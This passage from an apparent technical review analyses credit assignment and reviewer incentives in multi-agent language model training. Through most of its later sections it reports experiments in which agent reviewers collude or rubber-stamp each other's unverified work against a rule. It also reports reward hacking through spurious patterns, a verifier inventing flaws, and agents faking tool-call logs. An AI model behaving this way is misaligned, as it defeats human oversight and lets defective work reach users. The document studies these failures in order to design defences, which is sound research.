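Chen and colleagues tested C3's accuracy on mathematics problems with a team of two small language models, one writing a plan and the other a solution. They estimated the value of each alternative plan from 16 new runs and used these estimates as the reference. C3's ranking, based on four other runs per plan, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the reference. Two separate sets of 16 runs had a rank correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the best score possible on this test.

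A critic trained on the same kind of data from 400 other problems reached 0.29. Training it on up to four times as much data didn't close the gap. This counts against using a COMA-style critic to compare messages, though this critic was a small text model and a larger one might do better. A trained critic also needs no extra runs.

In training, C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. That was 8.28 points more than the stronger of two baselines, which gives every message in a run the same score. The result held across five training runs of each method. C3 can save computation because it regenerates only the messages after the one being tested. In a separate comparison, it used 37% fewer training tokens than a method with a learned critic.

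The size of the gain probably depends on an unusually tight limit of 512 tokens per message. With a limit of 2,048, the untrained model already scored 88.5%. C3 raised this to 89.5%, while the two competing methods reached 88.9% and 89.0%, though the second method's training later collapsed. Much of the 8-point advantage may therefore come from learning to finish within the shorter limit. C3 seems to measure credit well, but the evidence that better credit produces much better teams is weaker.

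### Removing an agent altogether

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (CCPO; Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures an agent's contribution by removing it, as the Wonderful Life Utility does. CCPO trains a thinker that writes out reasoning and a solver that uses it to answer a mathematics problem. The thinker's credit is the team's score minus the score the solver gets without seeing the reasoning. If the solver would have succeeded anyway, the thinker gets no credit, whereas a shared reward would have given it full credit.

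The solver's contribution can't be measured by removing it, because no other agent produces an answer. Its reward combines the team's score with the score it gets working alone, and the team's score gets more weight if the thinker has been helpful in the past.

All four models tested scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher on MATH500 when trained with CCPO than with a shared reward. Results on other benchmarks were mixed. On a smaller contest set, one model scored 10 points higher with CCPO and another scored 12.5 points lower. Each result comes from a single training run, and CCPO used extra computation to score the solver's solo attempts, so the smaller differences may not be meaningful.

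Removing an agent measures the value of having it there, not the value of what it wrote. Chen and colleagues prove that removal can shift the credit by an amount that more runs don't reduce, because later agents work from an empty message they would never normally receive. To measure this shift, they removed the first of three agents on 150 mathematics problems. The team's score moved up or down by about 0.16 on average, though some of that is sampling error.

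Li and colleagues nevertheless prove that removal doesn't bias the average policy update, as long as the score without the agent doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. The two results are compatible because the shift is the same for every message the agent could have written at that point, so it doesn't change which message gets the highest reward.

In the worked example, nothing ships without the coding agent, so removing it gives a result of 0. Its credit is then 0.80 for a careful patch and 0.60 for a polished one. Substituting one of its average patches instead gives credits of 0.10 and −0.10. The gap between the careful and polished patches is 0.20 either way. But if a developer used removal to compare different agents, the coder would look indispensable and the planner nearly worthless, just because the team can work without a plan but not without a patch.

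Removing an agent to measure its contribution can also add noise. Suppose that, on a given problem, the team succeeds 80% of the time and the solver alone 60%. Subtracting a separate solo attempt from each team result raises the variance from 0.16 to 0.40, because the solo attempt adds its own variance of 0.24. Li and colleagues show that subtracting the solo score can lower the variance compared with subtracting nothing, but GRPO already subtracts the group's average.

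Removing one agent at a time can give misleading credit when contributions interact. If two agents each fix the same bug, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets credit. If a release needs both agents' patches, each gets credit for the whole release. Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over every combination of the other agents, divide the total consistently but require many more runs.

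### Credit for finding things out

Some useful work shows up only in another agent's output. A coding agent might spend time confirming that a library is unsafe and then warn the agent working on the next module. Economists call the underlying problem *moral hazard*. An agent will make too little effort if the effort is burdensome and hard to observe, and the agent receives only part of the benefit.

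Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, turns this into a two-agent game. Each agent must choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, by paying a fee and giving up an easy reward of 0.35. It can then post a warning.

In one experiment, the information was worth 1.0 to the team and cost 0.55 to request, including a fee of 0.20. Asking therefore benefited the team, but an agent that received half the benefit would gain 0.50 and lose 0.55. As Malenfant varied the agent's share of the benefit, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched between asking and not asking close to the predicted point, with average errors of 0.013 to 0.030. Claude Fable 5 kept asking in 97.9% of the cases where asking left it worse off.

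Malenfant's remedy, an algorithm called CREDIT, replays the game with and without the question. The credit for asking is the score with the question minus the best score without it, the fee, and the lost reward. CREDIT repeats this calculation for four versions of the game that look identical but have different unsafe options, and uses the lowest of the four results, or zero if that is negative. It then uses these credits to improve the agents' written instructions without changing the models' weights.

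With Muse Spark 1.1, optimizing the instructions for the final score alone raised the team's success rate from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of opportunities on which agents asked fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The optimized instructions relied on a pattern in which the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant removed that pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when he reversed it, to zero. With CREDIT, the agents always asked, and they succeeded every time in all three settings.

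CREDIT can also teach agents to ask when they don't need to. With the pattern reversed, Claude Opus 4.8 still asked every time, though asking never beat the best run without it. Smaller models asked more often after CREDIT but still made mistakes when passing on or using the answers.

### When the final reward is the verdict

All of these experiments measured success against a known correct answer or the actual state of a game. Chen and colleagues say that C3's credit is exact for whatever final reward it receives, and Wolpert and Tumer prove the same kind of alignment for any G. Neither result establishes whether the final reward is good.

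The table shows the average credit that polished work earns compared with careful work in the worked example, for three choices of final reward.

| Final reward in the replay | Careful | Polished | Credit for polishing instead of taking care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, v | 0.76 | 0.82 | +0.06 |
| Shipped and sound, v × y | 0.72 | 0.54 | −0.18 |
| True outcome, y | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.20 |

If the final reward is the reviewer's verdict v, counterfactual credit still depends on that verdict. Running more replays only gives a more accurate estimate of the 0.06 advantage from polishing. Using a baseline without the coding agent doesn't help either, because the reviewer can't accept a patch that doesn't exist. The agent's credit is then v − 0, which is the same as acceptance-coupled reward.

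Comparing alternatives can even give the reviewer another way to influence credit. Suppose C3 compares four patches and the reviewer switches its verdict on one of them from rejection to acceptance. That patch's credit rises by 1, as it would if each patch were simply rewarded for acceptance, but the credit of each of the other three falls by 1/3. A reviewer could therefore favor one patch by rejecting the others.

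The same problem affects credit for seeking information. In the earlier example of two possible bug causes, learning the reviewer's hunch raises the chance of acceptance from 66% to 100%. This is worth 0.34 if the final reward is v, but if it is y, the hunch is worth nothing to an agent that has investigated the bug itself.

### Keeping, bypassing or freezing the reviewer

A reviewer that takes part in the replay can influence the agent's credit even if the final reward includes the true outcome. Rewriting an old module earns 0.10 more than ordinary careful work when the final reward is y alone, but the reviewer's bias against rewrites makes it earn 0.27 less when the final reward is v × y.

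The reviewer's influence is less obvious when the agent can revise rejected patches. Suppose a revision fixes every defect the reviewer catches, and the final reward is whether the revised patch is sound. Careful patches then end up sound 96% of the time and polished ones 72%. But an agent whose first drafts are sound only half the time reaches 100% if all its faults are obvious enough for the reviewer to catch. It earns more credit than the careful agent for work the reviewer partly did. That may be fine if reviews use no resources, but otherwise the developers would have to deduct credit for what each round uses.

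Developers can prevent the reviewer's verdict from affecting the credit by scoring each alternative patch as the agent submitted it, using y from a test or an audit. Replaying the later steps then adds little, because nothing that happens after submission changes the reward. For the last agent before the reviewer, the method reduces to a role-specific outcome reward with the other alternatives' average score as its baseline. Replays remain useful for earlier agents, such as a planner whose plan affects the patch.

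The drawback is that the agent no longer learns how to work with the reviewer. It gets no credit for writing a clear description that would help the reviewer catch a real defect, or for leaving a patch easy to revise. Bypassing the reviewer also requires an outcome for every alternative, including those the reviewer would have rejected, so four alternatives require up to four audits per task. Developers could reduce the number of audits by using the audit-corrected reward as the final reward. Since C3 only averages and subtracts rewards, polishing would still earn −0.20 on average, but with more noise.

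Freezing the reviewer is a weaker measure. If every replay uses the same fixed copy, all the alternatives are judged by the same standard, and the reviewer can't become stricter over time to punish an agent that ignores its demands. But the copy keeps its original preferences. If its verdict is the final reward, polishing still earns 0.06 more than careful work, and the agent can learn to influence it, as an agent did in the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues.

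Choosing one of five reviewers at random for each replay would limit each reviewer's influence on the reward, since changing one reviewer's verdict on a patch would move the expected reward by only 0.2. It wouldn't help against a weakness that all five share, such as a tendency to approve patches because they look polished.

### Scoring work that nobody acts on

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato et al., 2020) proposes a different kind of counterfactual. The agent chooses two actions independently, carries out one, and receives feedback only on the other. If the action it carries out corrupts the feedback, this changes the score of an unrelated action, so on average training doesn't reinforce tampering. Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, a design for an AI system that answers questions, applies a similar idea to predictions. The system earns a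 score only when nobody reads its answer, so it can't gain by making a prediction that causes itself to come true. In a coding pipeline, the agent could write two patches for each task, and the developers could ship one and score the other in a sandbox. The agent would then gain nothing if the shipped patch tampered with the tests or logs behind its reward. But polish is part of the scored patch. If the reviewer provides the score, polishing still earns 0.06 more than careful work and the reviewer keeps its leverage. If the developers use y instead, polishing earns 0.20 less, just as it would if they had scored the patch they shipped.

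## Paying the verifier so that it does not approve everything

Even when the coding agent's reward depends only on the outcome, developers have to decide how to reward the reviewer. The obvious choice is to reward correct verdicts. MarsRL does this by giving the reviewer 1 for a verdict that matches the outcome and 0 otherwise.

But a reviewer can often match the outcome without reading the patch. Since 80% of careful patches are sound, a reviewer that accepts them all is right 80% of the time. Reading them raises its accuracy only to 88%, because it still makes mistakes. If the reviewer loses more than 0.08 in reward for reading each patch, perhaps because the developers penalize long reasoning, it gets more reward by approving blindly.

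The problem grows as the coding agent improves. Suppose a share s of patches is sound, and the reviewer approves 90% of sound patches and rejects 80% of unsound ones when it reads them carefully. Careful reading is then right 0.9s + 0.8(1 − s) of the time. Blind approval is right s of the time, which is higher once s exceeds about 89%, so the reviewer does better by approving everything even if reading takes no effort. Rewarding the agent for outcomes is supposed to raise s, so if it works, it pushes the reviewer towards blind approval.

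The coding agent's audit-corrected reward would still average y, but at a 10% audit rate developers would need about 580 patches in each style, instead of 454, to tell careful work from polished work. Users would be harmed more, because 20 of every 100 careful patches would reach them with defects, instead of four.

### What a guess is worth

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) works out the incentive for a reviewer that has no evidence. Suppose the work is correct with probability p and a right verdict earns 10 points. Accepting earns 10p on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting earns more whenever p is above one half.

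Developers might respond with an extra penalty, λ, for accepting incorrect work. If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one −1, the average rewards are

- accepting: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)
- rejecting: (1 − p) − p

Rejecting earns more only if λ is greater than (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

| Share of work that is correct | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 60% (polished patches) | 1 |
| 80% (careful patches) | 6 |
| 87% (Luo and colleagues' experiments) | about 11 |
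| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The penalty has to grow without limit as the work improves, and a very large penalty makes training noisy because a few rare mistakes dominate the reward.

A moderate penalty is more useful when the reviewer could have read the patch. On this scale, reading careful patches earns 0.76 − 0.04λ and blind approval earns 0.60 − 0.20λ, so each extra point of penalty increases reading's advantage over blind approval by 0.16. Above a penalty of 6, however, blind approval earns less than blind rejection, which always earns −0.60. Above 34, reading also earns less than blind rejection.

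Developers could also weight the reviewer's reward so that sound and defective patches count equally. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a similar fix in *Critique to Verify* for a verifier that rejected too much. About 75% of the solutions in one of their training sets were wrong, and a verifier rewarded for correct verdicts soon tended to reject everything. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this.

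With equal weights, the verifier in the worked example earns 0.50 by accepting everything or rejecting everything, and 0.85 by reading careful patches. If it loses 0.01 for each patch it reads and earns a reward only for audited verdicts, the spot-checking rule of Gao and colleagues requires an audit rate of about 3%, compared with 12.5% without the weights. But the weights depend on the share of sound patches, so developers would have to update them as the agent changed.

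Penalizing every acceptance that lacks evidence, whether or not the work is correct, avoids this dependence. Accepting on a guess then earns 2p − 1 minus the penalty, while rejecting on a guess earns 1 − 2p. Rejecting is better once the penalty exceeds 4p − 2, which is at most 2. Developers also only need to know whether the reviewer had the evidence, not whether the work was correct.

### Two agents that check each other

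*PROVE* uses a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). Two agents play ten episodes, and each episode works like this:

1. Each agent completes its own task, such as deciding whether a Python function has a bug. The system keeps a log of every tool it used.
2. The agents exchange five rounds of messages, with a limit of 200 characters per message.
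3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow acceptance only if the agent has received the other's complete log.
4. Both agents earn 10 points for each verdict that was right. They learn which verdicts were wrong and write private notes, which they keep for later episodes.

Five messages hold about 1,000 characters, but a typical log has between 3,000 and 17,000, so the full log never arrives and the rules require the verifier to reject the work. Since the other agent's work is correct about 87% of the time, a verifier that follows the rules usually learns that its verdict was wrong.

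Shi and colleagues tested ten models, and in 93.6% of runs the two agents came to accept each other's work without the log. Luo and colleagues reanalysed ten of the task sequences. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks, 91.5%, and its agents accepted each other's work in 82% of episodes. All ten models solved at least 82% of their tasks, so all had the same incentive to accept. That incentive doesn't explain why Gemma's agents, which solved 86%, mostly did not accept each other's work.

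The agents were not trained during these runs but changed their behaviour through their own notes, and no agent pair started out accepting. Of 100 agents based on Qwen3.6, 98 wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first broke it. After such a note, an agent that had been rejecting switched to accepting in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other notes. A deployed reviewer with a long memory and accurate feedback could drift in the same way, even if its developers never trained it on its verdicts.

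### Rewarding verdicts for the evidence behind them

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with a reward that depends on whether the log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, verdict right | +1 | +1 |
| Complete log received, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is better than approving by 1, whatever the value of p. A correct verdict based on the log earns more than rejecting without it, so the agent has a reason to obtain the log. To decide whether the log arrived, a program cuts it into 50-character pieces and checks that at least 99% of them appear word for word in the messages. The agents still see the game's original points during training, and the new reward affects only the updates to their weights.

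Each agent also works on its own task, and *PROVE* rewards that work with +1 if the result is correct and −1 if it isn't, whatever the other agent's verdict. After four updates, agents trained with this reward solved 86.7% of their tasks and accepted each other's unverified work in 8.3% of episodes. Agents trained without it solved 80.8% of their tasks and accepted unverified work in 25.0% of episodes.

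The decoupling isn't complete, because an agent's messages earn the average of the two verdict rewards. If the other agent receives a complete log and misjudges it, the sender's reward for its messages falls by 1. A reviewer therefore still has some influence over how the worker presents its work, but none over how the worker does it.

Training took 192 runs of six episodes each. On ten task sequences that the model had not trained on, the share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%. Task success went from 87.0% to 86.5%, but the 95% interval for the change (−5.2 to +4.0 points) doesn't rule out a noticeable loss. The effect persisted with a reworded rule and different message limits. When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position.

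The trained agents rejected more, so they received more than three times as much feedback contradicting them. They still sometimes wrote notes that relaxed the rule, but they acted on such a note in the next episode only 9% of the time, down from 72% before training.

### What the evidence rule costs and what it misses

The reported percentages imply the following verdicts when messages were too short for the log:

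| Per 100 verdicts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work accepted | 62 | 5 |
| Incorrect work accepted | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct work rejected | 25 | 82 |
| Incorrect work rejected | 2.5 | 12.5 |

Training prevented ten bad acceptances per 100 verdicts but also caused 57 more rejections of correct work. This tradeoff is correct under the rule, but a coding pipeline run this way would ship almost nothing. The method makes sense only where developers can get the evidence to the reviewer.

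When the agents could send complete logs, the trained reviewers still accepted 92.3% of the work that came with a log, about the same as before training. The share of verdicts that accepted correct work and were backed by the full log rose from 40.5% to 50.5%, while acceptances without the full log fell from 47.5% to 33.0%. Some of the remaining cases were technicalities, such as complete logs whose formatting characters had changed in transit.

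The reviewers improved less at catching mistakes. In these runs they still accepted 15 of 28 incorrect pieces of work, compared with 18 of 26 before training, and they had the complete log in seven of the 15 cases. The reward in *PROVE* may explain this, because it gives reviewers a much stronger reason to insist on evidence than to study it. Once the log has arrived, the reviewer receives an ordinary outcome reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. If 87% of the work was correct, a reviewer that accepted every piece of logged work without reading the log would still average 0.74.

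The experiments cover one environment, with a rule that a program can check. Luo and colleagues point out that approving code only after the tests pass is a rule of the same kind, unlike rules whose evidence takes judgment to assess. The evidence must also be genuine. Agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts during a security incident at OpenAI in July 2026, so Luo and colleagues recommend signed tool outputs or logs that agents can't edit.

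### Paying for a bug the reviewer can demonstrate

A reviewer has more reason to study a patch if it earns a reward for proving that something is wrong. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested this with small language models that reviewed short Python functions, half of which contained a planted bug. A model could call a function correct and earn a reward b without any check, or call it buggy and supply an input that makes the function fail. Calling it buggy earned a reward r if a program confirmed the failure and nothing otherwise.

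Suppose the function is buggy and the model can give an input that makes it fail with probability p. If the reward is r for a confirmed bug and b for approval, reporting the bug earns pr on average and calling the function correct earns b, so the model does better by being honest when pr/b is above 1. For one of the models p was 0.735, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b.

In practice the reward had to be higher than that. With pr/b at 0.95, both models almost stopped reporting bugs. At 1.25, their bug reports first fell nearly to zero and were still recovering when training ended. Learning to approve correct functions caused this dip, because it also made the models more likely to approve buggy ones. At 2, both models kept reporting bugs and recognized correct functions about as often as before.

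Too large a reward for bugs caused the opposite failure. With the reward at 3, the models called only 45% and 52% of correct functions correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. Each figure comes from a single run, but they suggest that the range of workable rewards is fairly narrow. Bottman and Oblomkov propose starting with a generous reward and cutting it after the model gets better at finding bugs. This worked on a logic task, but they didn't test it on code.

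A program can confirm that a function fails on a given input, but many faults are harder to confirm. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that scores mathematical proofs and lists their flaws. When the reward depended only on the score, the verifier could earn full reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly while listing flaws that did not exist. The developers therefore trained a second model to check whether the listed flaws exist and whether they justify the score. That model also needs a trustworthy reward, but checking a flaw already pointed out should usually be easier than finding one.

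*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) also rewards its verifier according to a second model's assessment. It then runs the verifier eight times on each proof and accepts the proof only if all eight runs accept it. In the example, eight independent readings would cut the reviewer's acceptance of defective polished patches from 70% to 6%, but also its acceptance of sound patches from 90% to 43%. The drop for defective patches would probably be smaller in practice, because polish that misleads the reviewer once is likely to mislead it again.

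### After the reward stops

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether changing the reward fixes a reviewer that already approves everything, using a version of the peer-verification game with code tasks and two rounds of messages. Cahyono let pairs of agents play until both had accepted unverified work twice, saved their histories, and continued each history under different conditions. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted, based on 15 histories per model.

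| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty applied to every acceptance without the log, so it should have been large enough to discourage accepting. If the work was correct 87% of the time, accepting now earned −1.3 points on average and rejecting earned 1.3. Most agents kept accepting. Only GPT-6-Luna changed its behaviour much, and only when a message named the violation. Pairs that had never received a reward never both accepted, so the reward was needed to start the behaviour but not to keep it going.

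When one agent was replaced and the reward was off, the newcomer always rejected, but the remaining agent still accepted in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. With the reward on, mutual acceptance often returned. For Gemini, this happened within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with four of 15 when both agents were new. A pipeline that rotates its reviewers may therefore also need to clear their memories.

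Clearing only part of the agents' memory usually did not end mutual acceptance. Cahyono removed the past messages, the private notes or the stated reasons for verdicts, and it continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and removed part. In a small trial with GPT-6-Luna, limiting the agents' memory to their last two episodes ended mutual acceptance.

Making the rule possible to follow also worked immediately. Cahyono told the agents that they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. The reviewers accepted the faulty work in two of 135 cases. The trained reviewers in *PROVE* did far worse with complete logs available. But in Cahyono's test the faulty work always came with its log, and planted faults may be easier to spot than an agent's own mistakes.

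These results may overstate how persistent the behaviour is, because Cahyono continued only the pairs that had adopted it within ten episodes. In a different task, database search, mutual acceptance nearly ended when GPT-6-Luna was told that the reward had stopped, although that test used only five histories.

### Whether the agents are colluding

Both papers call this behaviour collusion, which normally suggests a secret agreement to cheat someone, but most of the evidence fits that description poorly. The agents faced a rule they couldn't satisfy and had instructions to maximize their reward while complying with it. In *PROVE*, about 86% of the work that the untrained agents accepted was correct.

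The agents also did not hide what they were doing. In one of Cahyono's tests, an auditor asked each GPT-6-Luna agent whether the complete log had arrived, and its partner would lose 10 points if it honestly answered "no". The agents that had been accepting each other's work answered honestly all 60 times. They also rarely accepted work after their partner had admitted that the work might be wrong.

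In five of the 15 Gemini histories and four of the 15 DeepSeek histories, the pair began by openly agreeing to accept each other's work. None of the GPT-6-Luna pairs did. Even after training with *PROVE*, one agent planned to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". Cahyono thinks it was reasonable for the agents to start accepting summaries when logs couldn't get through, and that the real problem is that they kept doing so after the reward stopped.

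"Collusion" suits the pairs that made a deal. "Rubber-stamping" seems more accurate for the rest, but it is no less serious for a pipeline. Developers learned nothing from an acceptance, because 86% of accepted work was correct, compared with 87% of all work. Reviewers are there to stop incorrect work, but they accepted it in about ten of every 100 verdicts.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that changing verifiers' incentives can work outside a simulation comes from pollution control. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to submit yearly environmental audits, but they chose and paid their own auditors. An auditor that reported high pollution risked losing the client, so the plant, in the role of the worker, had leverage over its verifier. A coding pipeline would have the same weakness if the coding agent could pick its reviewer, or if the reviewer's reward increased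 with the number of patches shipped.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants. About half stayed in the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat fee high enough to cover the measurements.
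- Independent engineers rechecked a random 20% of readings without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, fine particles from boilers, auditors reported 7% of plants above the limit, while independent rechecks found 59%. Many auditors reported values just under the limit, and the usual price of an audit was often too low to pay for the measurements.

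The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Pollution at the plants also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. More honest audits therefore seem to have reduced pollution only where a bad report could lead to a harsh penalty.

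The experiment can't show how much of this came from pay, because the treated plants received all the changes together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without random assignment, plants could still shop for a lenient auditor, and without rechecks, auditors could accept a higher fee and report as before.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the new system didn't work by attracting more honest firms. Extra income alone doesn't explain the effect either, since a firm could have spent it on better measurements in both groups. The accuracy bonus wasn't needed to start the improvement, because auditors already reported more pollution at the treated plants in the first year, when every auditor earned the same fee.

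The bonus may still have helped. When it began, reported pollution at the treated plants, which had been falling, jumped by 0.26 standard deviations, but there was no such jump at the other plants. However, the researchers did not randomize the bonus. At the same time, auditors received new plants, and the researchers showed them how accurate their first-year readings had been. That feedback alone might have made them more careful.

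Gujarat extended the reforms to the whole state in 2015, using software to assign the auditors. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the new scheme has random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic experts. 3ie doesn't mention a bonus for accuracy.

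## Choosing between bias and noise in the reward

A reviewer with a good incentive to be accurate should make fewer mistakes, so developers may want to put its verdict back into the coding agent's reward, at least with a small weight. The verdict needs no extra labels, arrives sooner than outcomes, and takes less work than an audit. Economists have studied the same choice in setting employees' pay, and their results are useful here if we allow for the differences between an employee and a trained model.

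### When a signal belongs in the contract

In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) considers an employer who sees an employee's results, which depend partly on luck, but not the employee's effort. He proves that pay should also depend on a second signal, such as a supervisor's report, if and only if the signal contains information about effort that the results don't. This *informativeness principle* holds however noisy the signal is, provided that collecting and using it costs nothing.

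Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), illustrates the principle with insurance. If precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not the amount of damage, the insurer should charge the customer a fixed sum after any break-in and cover the rest, because the amount of damage adds no information about the customer's precautions. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, researchers have tested whether chief executives' pay is efficient by looking for informative signals that the pay contracts leave out.

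In the worked example, the verdict does add information about how the agent worked:

| Per 100 patches | Careful | Polished | Careful ÷ polished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and accepted | 72 | 54 | 1.33 |
| Sound and rejected | 8 | 6 | 1.33 |
| Defective and rejected | 16 | 12 | 1.33 |
| Defective and accepted | 4 | 28 | 0.14 |

In Holmström's model, the best contract depends only on ratios like those in the last column. Three of them are equal, so the contract would give the same reward to every patch except those that were both defective and accepted. If that reward is 1 and the exceptions get 0, careful work averages 0.96 and polished work 0.72. Telling the two styles apart then takes 17 patches of each, compared with 40 when the reward is y.

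Under this principle, the reward should therefore use the verdict as evidence against the agent. Acceptance lowers the reward for a defective patch and never raises it for a sound one. Holmström also warns that an informative signal may not help if pay must take a simple form, such as a weighted sum. Here, adding the verdict to y would make the styles easier to tell apart only if the verdict had a negative weight.

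Developers shouldn't adopt this contract, though, because an agent could earn 1 every time by submitting code so bad that the reviewer always rejected it. The contract is so efficient only when the agent has just two styles to choose from. Holmström makes a similar criticism of early models of pay, in which the employee chose only how hard to work. A bonus for reaching a monthly sales target looks efficient in such a model, but a real salesperson can move sales from one month to the next. With a reward of y, it takes longer to distinguish careful from polished work, but the agent earns nothing for any kind of defective patch.

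### Noise costs samples instead of wages

Most people dislike uncertain pay, so an employer who uses a noisy measure has to compensate them for the risk. In Holmström's simplest model, the best share of measured output to pay an employee is

1/(1 + rσ²c)

where r is the employee's aversion to risk, σ² is the noise in the measure, and c is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. Reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, which makes r zero. The best share is then 1, however noisy the measure. In the coding pipeline, this means rewarding the agent with y in full.

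Noise still slows training. The number of patches needed in each style is four times the sum of the two variances, divided by the square of the gap between the average rewards. Doubling the variances doubles the number of patches, and halving the gap quadruples it.

Holmström points out that if a check reveals exactly what the employee did and the penalty can be very large, even a tiny chance of a check is enough. This fails for a trained model for the same reason that large, rare fines do. His advice that pay should depend on late information, if it is valuable, applies better. He also recommends comparing employees who face the same conditions, which filters out some of their luck. GRPO does something similar when it compares several answers to the same problem.

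### Distortion that more data can't remove

Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that a measure that differs from the employer's real objective generally gives the wrong incentives, even when the employee doesn't mind risk. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk, and treats the design of a contract as a trade-off between them. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, expresses this as a formula:

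value achieved = best possible value × alignment × precision

Precision equals 1 when the agent is indifferent to risk, so only alignment matters. In the basic model, alignment is the squared cosine of the angle between what the measure rewards and what the employer values. Suppose the employer values only care, while the measure rewards care and polish equally. The angle is 45 degrees, so alignment is one half and the employer loses half the possible value.

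The loss also depends on how the activities affect each other. In Budde's example, each activity makes the other easier, and alignment rises to three-quarters. If they interfere with each other to the same degree, the formula gives an alignment of one quarter. The coding agent is closer to this worse case because polishing takes effort away from care.

An employer can limit the damage from a flawed performance measure by tying a smaller bonus to it, since people may then not bother to manipulate it. Halving a model's reward doesn't have this effect, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels the change. The nearest equivalents are stopping training early and penalizing the model for moving far from its original behavior.

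A precise but biased measure can be the better choice if the bias is mild. Suppose the reviewer were as strict with polished work as with careful work, and so accepted 76% of careful patches and 62% of polished ones. Telling the two styles apart would then take 85 patches in each style, compared with 274 for the audit-corrected reward at a 10% audit rate. With the example's actual reviewer, however, the verdicts produce the wrong ranking, and more data only makes it look more certain. Developers can't tell from the verdicts alone which kind of reviewer they have.

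In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the same theory to AI agents and conclude that gaming is inevitable. In their model, quality has many dimensions and the evaluation rewards only some of them, so an agent with limited effort puts too little into the others. Tools make the problem worse because their interactions can add dimensions. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 20 tools create at least 210.

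The proof assumes that the evaluation rewards each dimension separately. A single measure that reflected all of them in the right proportions, such as the full value of a patch to its users, would avoid the distortion. Real outcome measures rarely do this. For example, a patch can go 30 days without a defect and still be hard to maintain. The model therefore gives developers a good reason to look for what y leaves out, but it doesn't prove that every reward must fail.

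### Mixing the verdict with the outcome

Suppose the reward is w × v + (1 − w) × y, where w is the weight on the verdict v. Careful work earns an average reward of 0.80 − 0.04w and polished work earns 0.60 + 0.22w, so careful work earns more when w is below 0.20/0.26, or about 0.77.

| Weight on the verdict | Advantage of careful work | Patches needed in each style | Soundness given up to a demanding reviewer |
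|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 40 | 0 points |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 47 | 0.8 points |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 67 | 2.1 points |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 214 | 4.5 points |
| 1 | −0.06 | 367 | 10.9 points |

The last column uses the earlier reviewer, which rejects one in ten otherwise acceptable patches if the agent refuses a demand. Mixing in the verdict saves no labels or time, since the developers still need y for every patch. It also doesn't help when y comes from noisy audits, because a weight of w on the verdict removes at most a fraction w of the noise's standard deviation but 1.3w of the gap between the styles.

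The limit of 0.77 also changes as the agent learns. If the agent learns to polish defective patches so well that the reviewer accepts all of them, the reviewer accepts 94% of polished patches overall, and the limit falls to 0.20/0.38, or about 0.53. A weight of 0.6 would be safe at first, with careful work earning 0.78 and polished work 0.73. But polished work would earn more than careful work once the reviewer accepted more than 88% of defective polished patches, and it could eventually earn 0.80.

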